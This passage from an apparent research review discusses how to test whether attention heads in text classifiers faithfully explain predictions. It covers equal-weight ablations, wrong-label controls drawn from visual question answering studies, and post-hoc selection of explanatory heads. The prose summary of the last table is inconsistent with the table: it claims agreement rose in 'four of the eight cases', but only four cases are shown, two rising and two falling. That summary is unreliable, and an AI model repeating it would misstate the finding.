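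Replacing a head's attention weights with equal weights shows whether its choice of words matters, which we cannot learn by removing the whole head. It is therefore the right test for CAML. If a code's probability stayed the same with equal weights, the highlighted words would not explain the prediction, even though the attention map is the code's only source of evidence.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), making the attention weights equal in one head at a time generally had the same effects as doing so in all heads at once, but weaker. Replacing each head's weights with its average pattern gave the same result as equal weights, which suggests that the conclusions do not depend much on which replacement is used.

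Sharply focused attention does not show that a head drives the prediction. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none.

Deleting the attended words from the text tests whether they affect the prediction at all. Serrano and Smith's method removes them only from the attention layer, by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Comparing the results would help show how the words affect the prediction. If deleting "total rehash" changes the prediction but zeroing the two words' weights in the supervised head does not, the model must be using them elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the vectors at other positions may still contain information about the two words.

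### Training on the wrong labels

Supervision sometimes improves accuracy. To test whether the improvement comes from the model learning to use the right evidence, a control experiment can train it on the wrong evidence and check whether the improvement remains.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this kind of control for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They studied HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to make its answers more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. These methods act on gradients rather than attention weights, but the logic of the control is the same. Shrestha and colleagues inverted the human importance scores to obtain the irrelevant regions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

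| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, same throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing throughout training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The gain of eight or nine points did not depend on the regions being relevant. In this test, the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a model that relies on the usual answers from training does badly. All the versions lowered accuracy on the training data, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that they helped by reducing the model's reliance on those answers. Training with a simple penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero, applied to 1 per cent of the training data, gave an accuracy of 48.9 per cent without any information about regions. On another dataset, where the usual answers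 stayed the same, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

Supervision with relevant regions somewhat affected which regions the models used. The most influential region was among the three most relevant for 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 20 per cent of SCR's, which was more than with the wrong regions. The models therefore relied on slightly better evidence, but this did not cause their gain in accuracy.

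Poor labels may have made the benefit of supervision look smaller than it is. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the relevant visual information is missing for many questions in both training and testing. In one dataset, matching objects by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were.

Correct labels can also do better than the control. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) trained a language model to write an explanation with each answer. On all but one of the test sets, the model was less robust when trained on shuffled explanations than on the original ones. The supervision is again of a different kind, so this result doesn't show what would happen with attention.

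When testing class-specific heads with wrong labels, it would be better to mark the same number of words in each text at random than to swap the "positive" and "negative" masks. If the masks are swapped in every text, a classifier that sees both heads can learn to read the positive head as evidence for the negative class, so accuracy would not drop even if the prediction depended entirely on the heads. If accuracy still improved with random marks, the gain would not come from marking the evidence. If the gain disappeared, the correct labels would have taught the model something useful, but possibly through shared layers and not through the head.

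### What is known about supervised heads

Two arXiv searches on 6 December 2026, one for ablations of class-supervised heads and one for controls with shuffled rationales, returned 16 results. None included either test on class-supervised heads, and the closest was Bouger and colleagues' study of an ordinary classifier. The searches were short and did not cover the papers that introduced the supervised methods, so such a study may still exist.

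Two experiments with supervised attention resemble a wrong-label control. SRA classified only slightly worse when Muscato and colleagues trained it on random words. In speaker diarization, a target that did not identify the speakers worked almost as well as the speaker masks.

### Choosing heads after training

A researcher can also train the classifier normally and then look for the heads that best explain it, instead of training a head to match the evidence. Basile and colleagues ranked heads this way for concepts such as countries. *On the Adaptability of Attention-Based Interpretability in Different Transformer Architectures* (Katsaki, Aivazidis and colleagues, 2023) does it for each class of each text. Its method, which extends an earlier one called Optimus, tries single heads, single layers and various ways of combining them. It keeps the combination with the best faithfulness score,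 which measures how the model's output changes when words are removed.

The table compares this selection with the average of all heads and layers. Faithfulness is measured by the method's own score, and agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Dataset | Model | Faithfulness, average | Faithfulness, selected | Agreement, average | Agreement, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
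| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | BERT | 0.488 | 0.876 | 0.514 | 0.443 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | RoBERTa | 0.266 | 0.876 | 0.274 | 0.408 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | BERT | 0.337 | 0.458 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | RoBERTa | 0.350 | 0.422 | 0.523 | 0.489 |

Selection raised the faithfulness score for all four models on both datasets, but agreement with people rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four. Katsaki and colleagues judged the selected combinations by the same score they had used to select them, so an improvement was almost guaranteed. With many candidates, some will score well by chance. A fairer check would use a different measure of faithfulness, such as how much the prediction changes when the selected heads' weights are made equal.

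This approach leaves the classifier unchanged, so it does not affect accuracy and needs no labelled words. If the model relies on strange evidence, the explanation may look strange too, which helps someone looking for faults. However, the selected head can change from one text to the next, so no head belongs permanently to a class. The method also has to run the model on many altered copies of each text. With BERT, it took 2.7 seconds per sentence pair even after Katsaki and colleagues sped it up. A class-specific head produces its attention map during the prediction, with almost no extra computation.
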